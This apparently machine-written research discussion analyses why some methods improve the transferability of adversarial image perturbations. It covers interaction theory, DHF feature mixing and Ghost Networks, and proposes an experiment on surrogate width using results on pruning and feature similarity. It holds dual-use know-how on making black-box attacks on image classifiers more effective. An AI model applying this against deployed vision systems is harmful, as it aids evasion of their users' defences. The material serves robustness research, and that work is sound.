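*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* attributes better transfer to weaker interactions between pixel changes. The interaction between two regions of a perturbation is the increase in loss from changing both, minus the increases from changing each alone, averaged over different sets of other changed regions. To second order, the sum of all interactions is $\delta^\top H_x\, \delta$, where δ is the perturbation and $H_x$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels.

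The theory explains why attacks with many steps produce stronger interactions. Let $\gamma_i$ be the gradient's component along the *i*-th eigenvector of $H_x$, $\lambda_i$ the matching eigenvalue and β the combined step size. If the attacker follows the raw gradient, a single step produces a perturbation with component $\beta\gamma_i$, whereas many tiny steps produce

$$\gamma_i\, \frac{e^{\beta\lambda_i}-1}{\lambda_i}.$$

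With β = 1, an eigenvalue of 0.1 gives $1.05\,\gamma_i$, close to the single-step value, but an eigenvalue of 2 gives $3.19\,\gamma_i$. Taking many steps therefore amplifies the directions in which the loss curves most, and these directions contribute most to the interactions.

The paper connects strong interactions with poor transfer through the surrogate's second most probable label. An attack on a picture of a cat may push it towards "dog" because the surrogate ranks "dog" second, but another network may rank a different label second. Weaker interactions are associated with a surrogate that spreads its remaining probability more evenly over similar labels, so the attack mainly lowers the probability of "cat". In tests on 50 ImageNet images with two ResNets and two DenseNets, perturbations of equal length transferred better when their interactions were weaker. The correlation was strong,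 but the perturbations may have differed in other ways that also affect transfer.

DHF is not among the twelve methods, but its mixing has the predicted effect under the paper's assumptions. These treat the loss as quadratic and assume that the perturbation does not significantly change which units are active. The features then change linearly with the pixels, and $d^\top H d$ equals the sum of interactions. With $g$ as the gradient at the clean feature map $z$, the average loss under mixing is

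$$L(z) + 0.9\; g\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.813)\; d^\top H d.$$

Mixing keeps 90% of the linear part and 81% of the interaction part, so the attack gains relatively less from pixel changes that depend on one another. The calculation holds equally for a network with no spare parameters.

This reasoning is hard to extend to Ghost Networks, which the paper includes among its twelve methods. At a single layer, zero-mean noise slightly increases the weight of the curvature term in an untargeted attack, so any reduction in interactions must come from something else, such as the way the noise builds up over many blocks. The assumption about active units is also questionable, because the pattern of active units affects transfer. In the ILPD experiments, Li, Guo and colleagues improved transfer by giving the surrogate the target's pattern.

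### Varying the number of spare parameters

If spare parameters cause the gain, the gain should grow with their number when accuracy stays the same. None of the studies discussed here tests this directly. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that neither more layers nor more parameters consistently improves a surrogate, and that a surrogate of moderate depth can beat both simpler and deeper ones. But this finding concerns transfer in general, not the gain from perturbing a surrogate's features.

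A direct test would be to train networks that differ only in width, select those with the same clean accuracy, and attack each surrogate with and without DHF. The result to record is the difference in success on a fixed set of separately trained targets. Taking this difference removes most of width's effect on ordinary transfer. Stopping the wider networks early to match the accuracy of the narrower ones would confound the comparison, because undertrained surrogates transfer better anyway.

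A wider network may lose less accuracy under the same masking, but its gradient may also change less. The test is therefore worth running twice, once with equal masking and once with the masking adjusted so that every surrogate loses the same accuracy. If transfer improves as the masked copies differ more from one another, regardless of width, that would favour the ensemble explanation. Measuring curvature and interactions on the same examples would show whether either falls as transfer improves.

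Pruning one trained network to different degrees would take less compute than training many, but it could distort the comparison. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested perturbations that each work on many images. Those made on networks pruned after training harmed the full network as much as a white-box attack would, probably because the networks share most of their weights. The targets would therefore have to be trained independently. The same paper finds that examples transfer better between networks of similar accuracy, another reason to hold accuracy fixed. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) argues that training a network to be easy to prune creates directions in which many images are vulnerable at once, so this kind of training could also distort the comparison.

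Pruning the target network seems to have little effect on transfer. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023), examples made on ResNet-50 fooled pruned networks about as often as unpruned ones. The weights that pruning removes apparently contribute little to the target's vulnerability, but the result doesn't show whether spare weights in the surrogate affect the examples made on it.

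Every surrogate should be tested on the same images, because using different ones could easily hide the effect of width. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained a surrogate and 100 targets on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, varying only the initial weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and recorded the share of targets that each example fooled. This share varied little between examples made from the same image (a standard deviation of 0.02) but much more across all the examples (0.18).

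The test would also have to measure how far the surrogate and target share features, using a measure that rotation does not affect. Stevinson and colleagues did something close to this by varying the width of the layer before the output in vision transformers. For each width, they trained five networks with different seeds and correlated the angles between class directions across the networks, with a correlation of 1 meaning that the arrangements match perfectly.

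| Dataset | Accuracy, narrowest to widest (%) | Correlation between seeds, narrowest to widest |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.7 to 89.3 | 0.99 to 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.3 to 70.2 | 0.89 to 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet | 55.5 to 58.8 | 0.90 to 0.99 |

The widest layer had five times as many dimensions as the narrowest. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where accuracy changed little, the wider networks had slightly more similar features. On CIFAR-10 their features were less similar, but accuracy also rose by 30 points. Extra width had no consistent effect on feature similarity. These experiments changed only one layer and did not disturb features during an attack, so they don't test whether width affects DHF's gain.
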